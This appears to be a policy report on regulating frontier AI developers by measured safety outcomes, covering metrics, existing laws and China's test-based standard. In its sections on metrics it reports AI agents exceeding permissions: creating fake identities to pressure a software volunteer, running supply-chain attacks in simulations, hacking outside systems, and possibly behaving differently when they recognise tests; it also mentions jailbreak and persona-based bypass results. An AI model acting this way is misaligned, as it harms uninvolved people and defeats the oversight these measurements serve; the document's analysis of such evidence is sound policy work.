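# Regulating AI developers by measured safety outcomes: how to design such a regime and enforce it

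## Outcome-based regulation and the case for applying it to AI developers

Outcome-based regulation, also called performance-based regulation, requires a firm to reach a measured result and lets the firm choose the method. Governments have long used it on polluters, carmakers and private utilities. They often tie a utility's earnings to the result, so that a water company earns more in a year when few customers lose their supply and less when many do. If the same approach were applied to artificial intelligence, a public authority would set a level of safety for each frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), measure whether the developer reached it, and reward or penalise the developer accordingly. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States instead require developers to write plans, run tests and file reports, and there is a serious argument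 that legislators were right to require no more.

### Three ways to write a rule

Suppose a state wants to reduce the dust from a factory chimney. Under technology-based regulation, it orders the factory to install a particular filter. Under outcome-based regulation, it sets an emission limit, say 20 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of gas, and lets the factory meet the limit with a filter, a cleaner fuel or a different furnace. Under process-based regulation, which much of the literature calls management-based, it orders the factory to find out where its dust comes from, write a plan to reduce it and keep records of the work.

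Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort these rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the state intervenes. A required plan applies at the planning stage, a required filter at the acting stage, and an emission limit at the output stage. The rules also differ in what officials need to know. To require a filter, officials must know which filter is good, and the factory then has little reason to look for a better one. To enforce an emission limit, they don't need to know which filter is good, but they do need a reliable gauge on the chimney. They can require a plan without either, but the factory may then emit as much dust as before.

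Massachusetts has a planning law of this kind, the Toxic Use Reduction Act. As Coglianese and Lazer described it, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace the chemicals through their plants, write a plan to use less, and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. The act did not oblige firms to carry out their plans, and the public could not read them. A factory could therefore comply without changing how it operated, but the hope was that managers who had to look for savings would find some worth making.

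### Activities, outputs and outcomes

The word "outcome" is used broadly. An activity is something the firm does, such as changing a chimney filter every month. An output is the direct, measurable product of that activity, such as the dust that leaves the chimney. An outcome is the change in the world that the public wanted, such as fewer people with lung disease. The emission limit, the standard textbook case of outcome-based regulation, is strictly a limit on an output. Lung disease near a factory has many causes and takes years to appear, so nobody could fairly charge the factory for it each year.

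Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, explains that such rules differ in how far the required result is from the regulator's real goal, how specific that result is, how the regulator determines performance, and who has to prove compliance. Two such rules can have very different effects, so evidence that one worked is only weak evidence that the other will.

For an AI developer, an activity might be the hours staff spend on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The matching output is the share of those attempts that succeed, and the outcome is how much fraud and how many break-ins or deaths the model helps cause. A developer can double its red-teaming hours without lowering the success rate of attacks, and it can lower the success rate on a known set of attacks without making anyone safer.

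A second distinction is between lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, such as hospital admissions near the factory or reported incidents with an AI model. A leading indicator is meant to predict harm, such as a pressure reading that warns of a torn filter or a model's failure rate in testing. Lagging indicators are hard to dispute, but they arrive late and are close to useless for rare disasters. California's frontier AI law concerns "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A yearly count of such incidents could stay at zero for both a careful developer and a reckless one until a catastrophe happened. Leading indicators are available much sooner, but their usefulness depends on how well they predict the harm, and there is almost no record of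 catastrophic harm from AI against which to check them.

### How utilities use it, and why

Most experience with tying money to results comes from utilities. Typically, a private company supplies water or electricity, often as the only supplier in its area, so unhappy customers cannot switch. Its licence or contract lists targets and how to measure them. An independent regulator, a public body with legal powers and protection from day-to-day direction by ministers and the firms it regulates, limits the company's prices or revenue, usually for several years. The company's performance against the targets then raises or lowers what it may charge.

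In a hypothetical example, a regulator allows a water company revenue of £200 million a year and sets a leakage target of 50 million litres a day. The company may collect an extra £500,000 for every million litres below the target and must give up the same amount for every million above it. If the company cuts leakage to 46 million litres, it earns an extra £2 million. If the repairs cost £1.2 million, it keeps £800,000. The regulator does not need to know what the repairs cost or whether new pipes were better value than more inspectors.

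This arrangement addresses an information problem. The company knows its own costs and how hard it is trying, while the state mostly relies on what the company reports. If the state refunds whatever the company spends, the company has no reason to spend less. If the state fixes a price without checking the service, the company keeps whatever it saves, even by letting the service decay. A fixed price with performance targets lets the company keep its savings but charges it for those that come out of the service. Coglianese and Lazer make the general point that firms usually find it easier than governments to work out how to reach a social goal, but have no motive to bear the cost of reaching it or to reveal what they know. Paying for results gives them a motive, but it does not remove the problem altogether, since someone still has to choose the target, and the company has every reason to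 claim that 50 million litres is extremely hard to achieve.

Unlike water companies, AI developers compete for customers at prices that no regulator sets, so the money in an AI scheme would have to come from penalties, fees or some other source.

### The case for results in AI

Rules that require a particular technique can quickly become outdated in a field where techniques keep changing. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a specific rule that would require developers to fine-tune models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Such a rule would hold developers to that method even if a better one were found. The paper's wider argument rests on assumptions familiar from utility economics: developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but their incentives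 differ from the public interest, and regulators have too little expertise and information.

Schuett and colleagues recommend broad principles at first, with close oversight of how each developer applies them and more specific rules later. They do not conclude that the state should set outcome targets, which are an alternative solution to the same problem. Under a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", officials must judge each developer's practices case by case, and the developer can dispute every judgement. A numerical target sets the test in advance, but this is an advantage only if the number tracks safety.

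Rules about method can also miss the harm. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point out that a ban on racial variables in AI models will not end discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate from postcodes and other data that correlate with race. They use this example to argue against all rigid rules, but strictly it counts only against rules about inputs. A rule based on the measured difference in how a system treats two groups would catch discrimination based on postcodes.

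The public also cares much more about whether AI systems hurt people than about whether the paperwork is in order. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 statement by the US advocacy group ARI, complains that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years. ARI wants mandatory, government-backed standards, which need not be outcome targets, but outcome-based regulation is meant to address the same complaint.

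The weakest premise in this case is that developers know their systems best. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study with funding from Microsoft, agrees that developers understand the limitations and known failure modes of their models. But developers do not know how customers will use the models. The firms that adapt a model for a bank or a hospital know more about its use and less about its flaws, and nobody sees the whole chain. A law that put the entire burden on one party would make that party liable for things it could neither know nor control. This is a reason to prefer measuring results close to the developer, such as failures in testing or the conduct of AI agents on the developer's own computers, over harms that arise several companies downstream.

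### Coglianese's conditions

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent more than twenty years studying when each type of rule works, and he is the most persistent sceptic of outcome rules for AI. In the framework he set out with Lazer, the choice of rule depends on how much it costs the government to measure the result and how similar the firms are, both to each other and over time. An outcome rule is workable where measurement is cheap, even if the firms differ. A technology rule is workable where firms are alike and their technology is stable, even if nobody can measure the result. Where firms differ and measurement is expensive, both types work badly, and Coglianese and Lazer recommend process rules. The measurement can be indirect. For example, officials can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into it.

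Coglianese puts AI among the cases where firms differ and measurement is expensive. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that an outcome rule needs a result that the regulator can specify clearly and monitor, and enough staff to monitor it. Under voluntary standards, algorithms should be "fair" or "safe", but he doubts that anyone can turn such words into a test, and he asks how safe is safe enough. Coglianese and Crum add that the outputs of concern are often too many, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They would have firms identify possible harms, test for them, document what they find and submit to audits. They cite research that found less toxic air pollution in states with pollution-planning laws, and less foodborne illness after the United States made food processors plan for hazards. Coglianese acknowledges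 that there is less evidence on the long-term effect of process rules, and that firms' efforts can decline into rote paperwork.

Even when a regulator can measure an outcome, the measure can mislead. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, also by Coglianese, recalls that Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with cars that ran cleanly only during tests. An AI model may likewise behave differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, even if no engineer designed it to. A measure can also fail without any deceit. When American regulators required child-resistant containers for medicines, adults found them hard to open too, and many left the bottle open afterwards, which raised the risk of child poisoning. A target for AI models that counted only dangerous answers would risk a similar mistake, since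 a model can meet it by refusing harmless questions about medicine.

The argument from variety against outcome rules is weaker for frontier developers than for AI as a whole. Coglianese considers uses of AI ranging from film recommendations to cancer screening, whereas frontier developers are a handful of companies with broadly similar products. He and Crum also allow exceptions. A car's AI-assisted brakes can take the same test as any other brakes, and a rule could require a chatbot to offer a crisis line to a user who asks how to harm himself. Other results may be just as countable, such as unauthorised actions, in which an AI agent exceeds the permissions for its task. The argument from measurement still applies fully to rare catastrophes. The case for outcome rules therefore looks good where failures are frequent enough to count and the developer can control them, and poor elsewhere.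 Coglianese and Crum accept that process rules can be combined with targeted rules of other kinds, so a government need not choose one kind for everything.

### What the laws require in December 2026

Legislators have so far chosen to regulate process. The table lists the duties under four laws. The California entries come from the statute, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the European Union entries come from Schuett and colleagues. The New York and Illinois entries come from two law firms' summaries, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* by Latham & Watkins (2026).

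| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In application since August 2025 | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the EU AI Office |
| California SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
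| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report incidents within 72 hours; register with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party |

None of the four sets a required level of safety, unlike China's technical standards, which set numerical limits that chatbots must meet in tests. The European duty to "mitigate" risks comes closest to requiring a result, but the act does not say how much risk may remain.

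California's law is closer to outcome-based regulation than it looks, because the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. Each developer writes this framework itself, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. Massachusetts, by contrast, did not provide penalties for firms that break their toxics plans. A California developer that wrote a numerical safety target into its framework would be legally bound by it, but developers have little reason to include one. A developer may also rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, since the law defines large developers as those with revenue above $500 million a year.

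The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026), so a developer whose models had become more dangerous could pass if it had followed its own procedures. Illinois may also charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the scheme, but it divides that cost pro rata, regardless of their safety records.

There is a case for treating these laws as a first stage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. Some of that evidence will come from the state's Office of Emergency Services, which from 1 January 2027 must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly, anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be a limited lagging indicator, because most of the incident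 categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the remaining one covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. Reed and colleagues cite a press report of July 2026 about an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform by itself. Such an event would apparently not count if it hurt nobody and involved no such deception.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Federal attempts to override state AI laws consist of an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, also covers transparency, audits and incident reports. Davis Wright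 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount in practice to a national standard because frontier developers offer their models nationwide.

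## Choosing which outcomes to measure

A regulator that wants to reward or penalise AI developers by results has to decide which results to count. For a water company, leaks and burst pipes are obvious candidates. AI developers have plenty of published numbers to choose from, but most come from researchers studying a model, and nobody chose them as a basis for financial rewards or penalties.

### Five tests for a metric

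A safety metric is a defined quantity, with a stated way of measuring it, used to judge how safe a developer's systems or conduct are. A metric that is going to carry rewards and penalties should pass five tests:

1. It tracks the harm. When the number improves, people should be safer. The share of dangerous answers in a test tracks harm only if those answers would have helped somebody do damage.
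2. The developer can influence it. The total amount of online fraud in a country rises and falls mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with any one model.
3. Somebody can attribute each event to a developer. This is a separate matter from influence. A developer can make its model less willing to write phishing emails, but the person who receives such an email can't tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did.
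4. It varies enough to tell firms apart. If every developer scores zero, or every developer scores 100%, the number does not separate the careful ones from the reckless ones.
5. It is costly to fake. The cheapest way to improve the number should be to make the system safer. If it is cheaper to stop looking for failures, or to train the model on the test questions, some firms will do that instead.

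Hardly any metric passes all five tests, because metrics that do well on some tend to do badly on others. Deaths are a direct measure of harm, but they are rare and often hard to attribute. Test scores are easy to attribute and vary a lot, but they are easier to game, and we can only guess how closely they track harm. It is usually better to combine metrics with different weaknesses than to search for a perfect one.

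### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that in 2004 the refinery had reported the lowest injury rate in its history, roughly a third of the average for American refineries.

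The low injury rate could be accurate and still mislead, because most recorded injuries are falls, cuts and strains. Gloves and handrails help prevent those, but preventing explosions takes other measures, such as working level gauges and tested alarms. The same vent stack had released flammable material in several serious incidents over the previous decade, and in most earlier start-ups the liquid in the tower had risen too high. Such warning signs don't show up in an injury rate unless somebody gets hurt. A separate panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its major hazards were under control.

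BP could influence its injury rate, and nobody disputed whose workers the rate covered. The rate tracked one kind of harm, but not the kind that killed 15 people. A regulator therefore has to check, for each kind of harm, whether a metric tracks it. A developer could reduce rude or biased chatbot answers every year while its agents became more inclined to break into other people's computers.

### Counting harm and counting reports

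The most direct approach is to count harm in the world, such as deaths, stolen money or intrusions. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). But nobody publishes how many tasks AI agents carry out worldwide, so a regulator can't tell whether this was one break-in per million tasks or per billion, or whether OpenAI's agents do worse than a competitor's. Knowing the number of tasks still wouldn't help with catastrophes, which are too rare to measure by annual counts.

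Near misses are more common, and many came to light in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes further cases in which the two companies' models tried, sometimes successfully, to compromise outside systems. But the number of reports depends on how hard anyone looks, and a developer that reviews nothing will have nothing to report. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. That is about 21 per million runs, a rate that can't be calculated for most incident counts because they lack a denominator. If a regulator charged developers for every reported incident, they could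 reduce the charge most cheaply by searching less, so reports are better used to discover what else to measure than as a target.

### Unauthorised actions by agents

The best-known figures on unauthorised actions come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

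Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, out of 43 attempted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 1, out of 35. The five other models had none in 44. The total depends on what counts as one event. AISI catalogued 19 separate actions in the 10 runs, but most of them came from one sustained effort by one agent. A regulator could therefore count the same three days of activity as 19 events, 10, or little more than one.

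These figures depend heavily on the test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within its scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI warns that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, so 10 in 122 does not mean that a product on sale would fail 8% of the time.

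AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) provides a second set of figures, from a simulation in which no action could reach a real target. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessors did so less often, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The cyber classifiers were again off. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. It may also have noticed that the environment was simulated, which could have affected the figures.

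Both counts have strengths as candidate metrics. The tester knows exactly which model acted, the behaviour is close to a serious harm, and the scores vary widely. Their main weakness is that whoever sets the test conditions largely determines the score. AISI has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A lower count next year might therefore reflect only those changes.

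OpenAI's own figures give the opposite ranking. The company simulated its staff's internal coding tasks and reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security firm's analysis, gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about 627 and 1,346 per million. By AISI's measure, Astra is more than four times as bad as Sol. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding work and a hacking challenge give an agent very different opportunities to misbehave. But whether a regulator rewarded or penalised the new model would have depended on which measure it had adopted.

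OpenAI's numbers also show a pattern similar to Texas City's. Socket notes that flags for credential-searching, in which an agent looks for passwords or access keys, were more frequent for Astra even though its total was lower. If credential-searching is a typical first step towards a serious break-in, the total could improve while the most worrying part of it got worse. A regulator could reduce this danger by measuring ordinary work separately from deliberately difficult tests and by grading events by severity.

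### Safeguards, capabilities and security

Tests of safeguards measure how often a model helps with requests that it should refuse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs such tests. In 2025, NIST reported that the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. These rates are shares of a set of requests written for the test, so they depend heavily on which requests are chosen. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, also Chinese, refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks but never refused on 10 tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated malicious purpose.

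Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do if it tried. On expert-level cyber tasks set by AISI, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These tests can quickly become too easy to measure further increases in capability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, where Sol had already scored 94%. The bigger objection is that a high score is not misconduct. A model that can find flaws to exploit can also find them for repair, which customers pay for. A target for low capability would push developers to make their models less useful, or to have them underperform during the test, which is easy. It makes more sense to use capability results to decide how strict the targets for a model's safeguards and conduct should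 be, with stricter targets for more capable models.

The last family of outcomes covers the security of model weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, and how quickly a developer responds to problems. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. But a yearly count of known thefts would probably be zero for nearly every developer, and it would reward a firm that failed to notice a theft. The share of staged break-ins that succeed would be more informative.

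Response times are easier to measure, if the regulator decides when the clock starts. In AISI's incident, the agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July 2026, and monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July. Staff contained the problem about an hour after the alarm, which was about three days after the behaviour began. Timing responses from the alarm would favour a developer with bad monitoring, because its alarms would come late or never.

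The table applies the five tests to all six families. The ratings are rough judgements, and a good definition can improve some of them.

| Family | Recent figure and its denominator | Tracks the harm | Developer can influence it | Attributable | Varies between firms | Costly to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the world | One confirmed break-in at an Australian government portal; no denominator | Yes | Partly | Often not | Not for catastrophes | Mostly |
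| Reported incidents and near misses | 3 incidents in 141,006 test runs reviewed | Partly | Yes | Usually | Yes, but partly with effort spent looking | No |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | 10 of 122 test runs; 34 flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | Fairly well, if graded by severity | Yes | Yes, on the developer's own systems | Yes | Partly; depends on access to logs |
| Resistance of safeguards | 94% against 8% of malicious requests in a test set | Partly | Yes | Yes, until someone alters a copy | Yes | Partly; depends on keeping the questions secret |
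| Dangerous-capability results | 71.4% against 48.6% of expert-level cyber tasks | Weakly | Yes, but by weakening the model | Yes | Until scores reach the maximum | No |
| Weight security and speed of response | Three days to detection and one hour to containment, in one incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Thefts no, response times yes | Staged break-ins yes, self-reported times no |

### China's standard for generative AI

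China's government already applies numerical pass marks to AI models through the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports a compulsory filing procedure. Companies whose services can shape public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they launch (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Companies had filed 663 models by 1 December 2025, according to *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

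The core of the standard is three tests of what a model produces:

| Test | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest permitted sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
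| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In samples of 300 questions each, a model may answer at most 15 that it should refuse and refuse at most 15 that it should answer. The 90% threshold is in the main text, but these two refusal limits are in an appendix of assessment methods "for reference". The main text requires only that the model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The appendix also calls for updating all three question banks at least once a month. Other numerical limits apply to training data. For example, a company may not collect from a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

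This standard defines safety as the absence of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or danger to health. The other two are inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medicine. None is specifically about cyberattacks, biological weapons or agents that exceed their permissions, although a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit might cover some of these.

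Pairing the two refusal marks is good design because the second stops a model from passing by refusing harmless questions. The questions a model should not refuse must cover China's political system, ethnic groups and history, among other topics, so a company can't block politics altogether.

Limiting both forbidden content and refusals can still let false answers through. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the foreign ones at most 2.8%. But some models gave false answers, and one described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. That doesn't count as a refusal, and the standard requires accuracy but sets no pass mark for it. A company under pressure to avoid both forbidden content and refusals might well end up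 with a model that gives evasive or false answers.

The standard's effect is hard to determine. Pan and Xu tested models from before it took effect, and they caution that their comparison does not show that regulation caused the refusals. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was the one released before China's rules on generative AI came into force in August 2023, but this only suggests that the rules had an effect. Cui and colleagues tested 20 models on 2,303 questions based on the Chinese requirements, and 5 of the 11 foreign models also met the compliance threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly above the Chinese model Qwen3 at 98.0%. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on socialist values and the Chinese constitution. Much of the score therefore seems to reflect training that developers do anyway.

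The score is also sensitive to how a model is tested. When Cui and colleagues added a dangerous persona and an instruction not to refuse, compliance fell from 97% to 91% for Chinese models and from 89% to 61% for the others. The legal experts who judged a sample of answers agreed only moderately on which ones complied. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that the models with the strictest refusals were not the hardest to circumvent. CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

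There are also signs of training to the test. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that coach chatbots for the 2,000-question exam. This account is second-hand, but one would expect such coaching when a company's right to launch depends on a known type of test.

A good result on the Chinese test is also not necessarily evidence that a model is safe against other dangers. Seven months after the standard took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model that never refused to build an attack in CAISI's tests. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did. CAISI is an American agency assessing a foreign competitor, and it tested a downloaded copy, whereas the standard covers Z.ai's own service, which may have added filters. Still, nothing in the standard's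 list of 31 risks would have required Z.ai to make the model refuse to build attacks more often.

China has therefore shown that a state can write numerical tests for AI models and apply them to hundreds of products. Companies can influence the results, since they control what their own services produce, and each result can be attributed to a particular company. But the tests are fairly easy to fake, and whether they track the harm depends on whether you accept the Chinese government's list of harms. None of these studies measured whether any harm became rarer.

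### When several parties share in causing the harm

AI developers differ from water companies in that their products usually cause harm through other people's use of them. In AISI's incident, for example, Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but AISI opened the internet connection, switched off the filters and in some runs gave the agent a faulty prompt. If a regulator charged Anthropic for all nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong, the company would be paying partly for AISI's settings, but if it charged for none, every developer could blame its customers' configurations. Testing models under common conditions partly solves this problem, though it doesn't settle who should pay for a particular event. In broadly the same exercise, Mythos 5 went wrong in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. AISI's choices applied to both, so the difference mainly reflects the models.

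Outside a test, more parties contribute to an outcome. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on a developer's model and mistakenly gives it access to account records, and a fraudster then tricks it into revealing them. The developer could have made the model harder to trick, the bank could have restricted its access, and the fraudster committed the crime. A regulator might divide the blame case by case, as courts do, but that is slow and would mean litigating every monthly figure.

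Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the clearest case of this problem. CAISI points out that anyone who hosts such a model can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how well it resists hostile prompts. Liu and colleagues distinguish filters on a provider's servers, which protect only that service, from restrictions in the weights, which are part of every copy. But someone with a copy can train those restrictions away. The developer doesn't see logs of how people use their copies and can't recall the copies.

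A regulator should probably count only events on systems where the developer runs the model and keeps the logs, and test open-weight models before release, including after testers have tried to remove the safeguards. Counting every event involving any copy of a model against its developer would be unfair. But if the regulator counted nothing and required no such tests, a developer could escape scrutiny by publishing its weights and letting other companies run the model. Under this approach, most misuse of copies run by others would go uncounted, so the state would still need ordinary liability and criminal law to deal with it.

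### The running example: Developer D

Developer D is a hypothetical frontier developer, and all of its numbers are invented. Its AI agents carry out 10 million tasks a month for customers and its own staff, on computers that D controls. D commits to at most 5 unauthorised actions per million tasks, or 50 a month. This is a performance commitment, the level of a metric that a regulated firm must reach in a given period.

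AISI's 19 actions in 10 runs could be counted as 19 or as 10, so the regime needs a rule for what counts as one action. For Developer D, everything an agent does outside its permissions within one task counts as one unauthorised action, however many steps it takes. The permissions are those on record when the task starts, so D can't widen them afterwards to excuse what the agent did. This metric does reasonably well on the five tests. D trains and runs the agents, it can trace every event to a task, and the available evidence suggests that models differ widely in how often they take unauthorised actions. The hardest test for the metric to pass is being difficult to fake, because the logs that reveal an unauthorised action belong to D.

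It is hard to tell whether 5 per million is demanding. Anthropic's review found about 21 incidents per million runs, but those runs were hacking exercises in an environment connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's simulation produced 627 flags per million tasks for Astra, but a flag is not a confirmed unauthorised action. At D's committed rate, a sample the size of OpenAI's, 54,218 tasks, would contain about 0.27 unauthorised actions on average. Most such samples would contain none, so the regulator could learn little from them.

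The denominator of a rate has to be defined as carefully as the numerator. Suppose that D's agents commit 200 unauthorised actions in a month. Over 10 million tasks this is 20 per million, four times the rate D committed to. If D split every task into ten smaller ones, it would report 100 million tasks and a rate of 2 per million without preventing any of the actions. The regulator therefore has to define a task, for example as one complete request from a user, or limit D to 50 unauthorised actions a month regardless of volume. A fixed monthly limit would penalise D for growing.

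Finally, D's commitment counts all unauthorised actions equally. If 40 agents each opened a file they had no permission to read in one month, and another agent planted malicious code in software used by hospitals, the total would be 41 actions and D would comfortably meet its commitment. After Texas City, a scheme that rewarded D for such a month would be hard to defend, so the regulator would need to count severe actions separately.

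## Setting targets and testing whether they are met

Once a regulator has chosen a metric, it must decide what result to require. Developer D has committed to at most 5 unauthorised actions per million tasks, but the limit could just as well be 2 or 20. A regulator can set an absolute level, require the firm to improve on its past results, compare the firm with its peers, or state the highest probability of catastrophe it will tolerate. It must then judge from limited data whether the firm met the target, and chance affects that judgement more than one might expect.

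### Fixed levels, past results and peers

An absolute level is easy to understand, and a firm can plan for it years ahead, but it is hard to know which level is both safe enough and achievable. Developers' published commitments are little help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 developers and found that none set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A regulator would have almost no existing figures to work from, and might do well to collect a year or two of data before attaching consequences to it.

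A regulator that demands an improvement on past results doesn't need to know what is achievable. It can ask D for 10% fewer unauthorised actions than last year. But this favours firms with a bad record. D, at 50 a month, has to get down to 45, while a careless rival at 500 a month can meet its target with 450. It also gives firms a reason to hold back, because showing how much they can achieve may bring harder targets. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

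Suppose D could cut its unauthorised actions from 50 a month to 40 at a one-off cost of $5 million, and the regulator pays it $20,000 for each action below the target. (These figures, like all of D's, are invented.) If the target stays at 50 for five years, D avoids 600 actions and earns $12 million, which more than covers the cost. If the regulator resets the target every year to the previous year's result, D earns $2.4 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, so it does better by staying at 50. Fixing targets for several years weakens the ratchet but doesn't remove it. An improvement in the fifth year would earn only one year of rewards before the reset, so D would rather wait until the next period starts.

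A regulator can avoid the ratchet by basing D's target on other firms' results, which D can't influence. Peer comparison also cancels out shared bad luck. If someone publishes a new jailbreak that works on every model, all the rates go up and the ranking hardly changes. But this works best with dozens of similar firms, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. If four developers all had a true rate of 50 events a month, the gap between the best and the worst would typically be about 15 by chance alone. Developers' products also differ, so a firm whose agents write software may look worse than one whose agents answer emails. And four firms can easily reach a tacit understanding that nobody will improve much.

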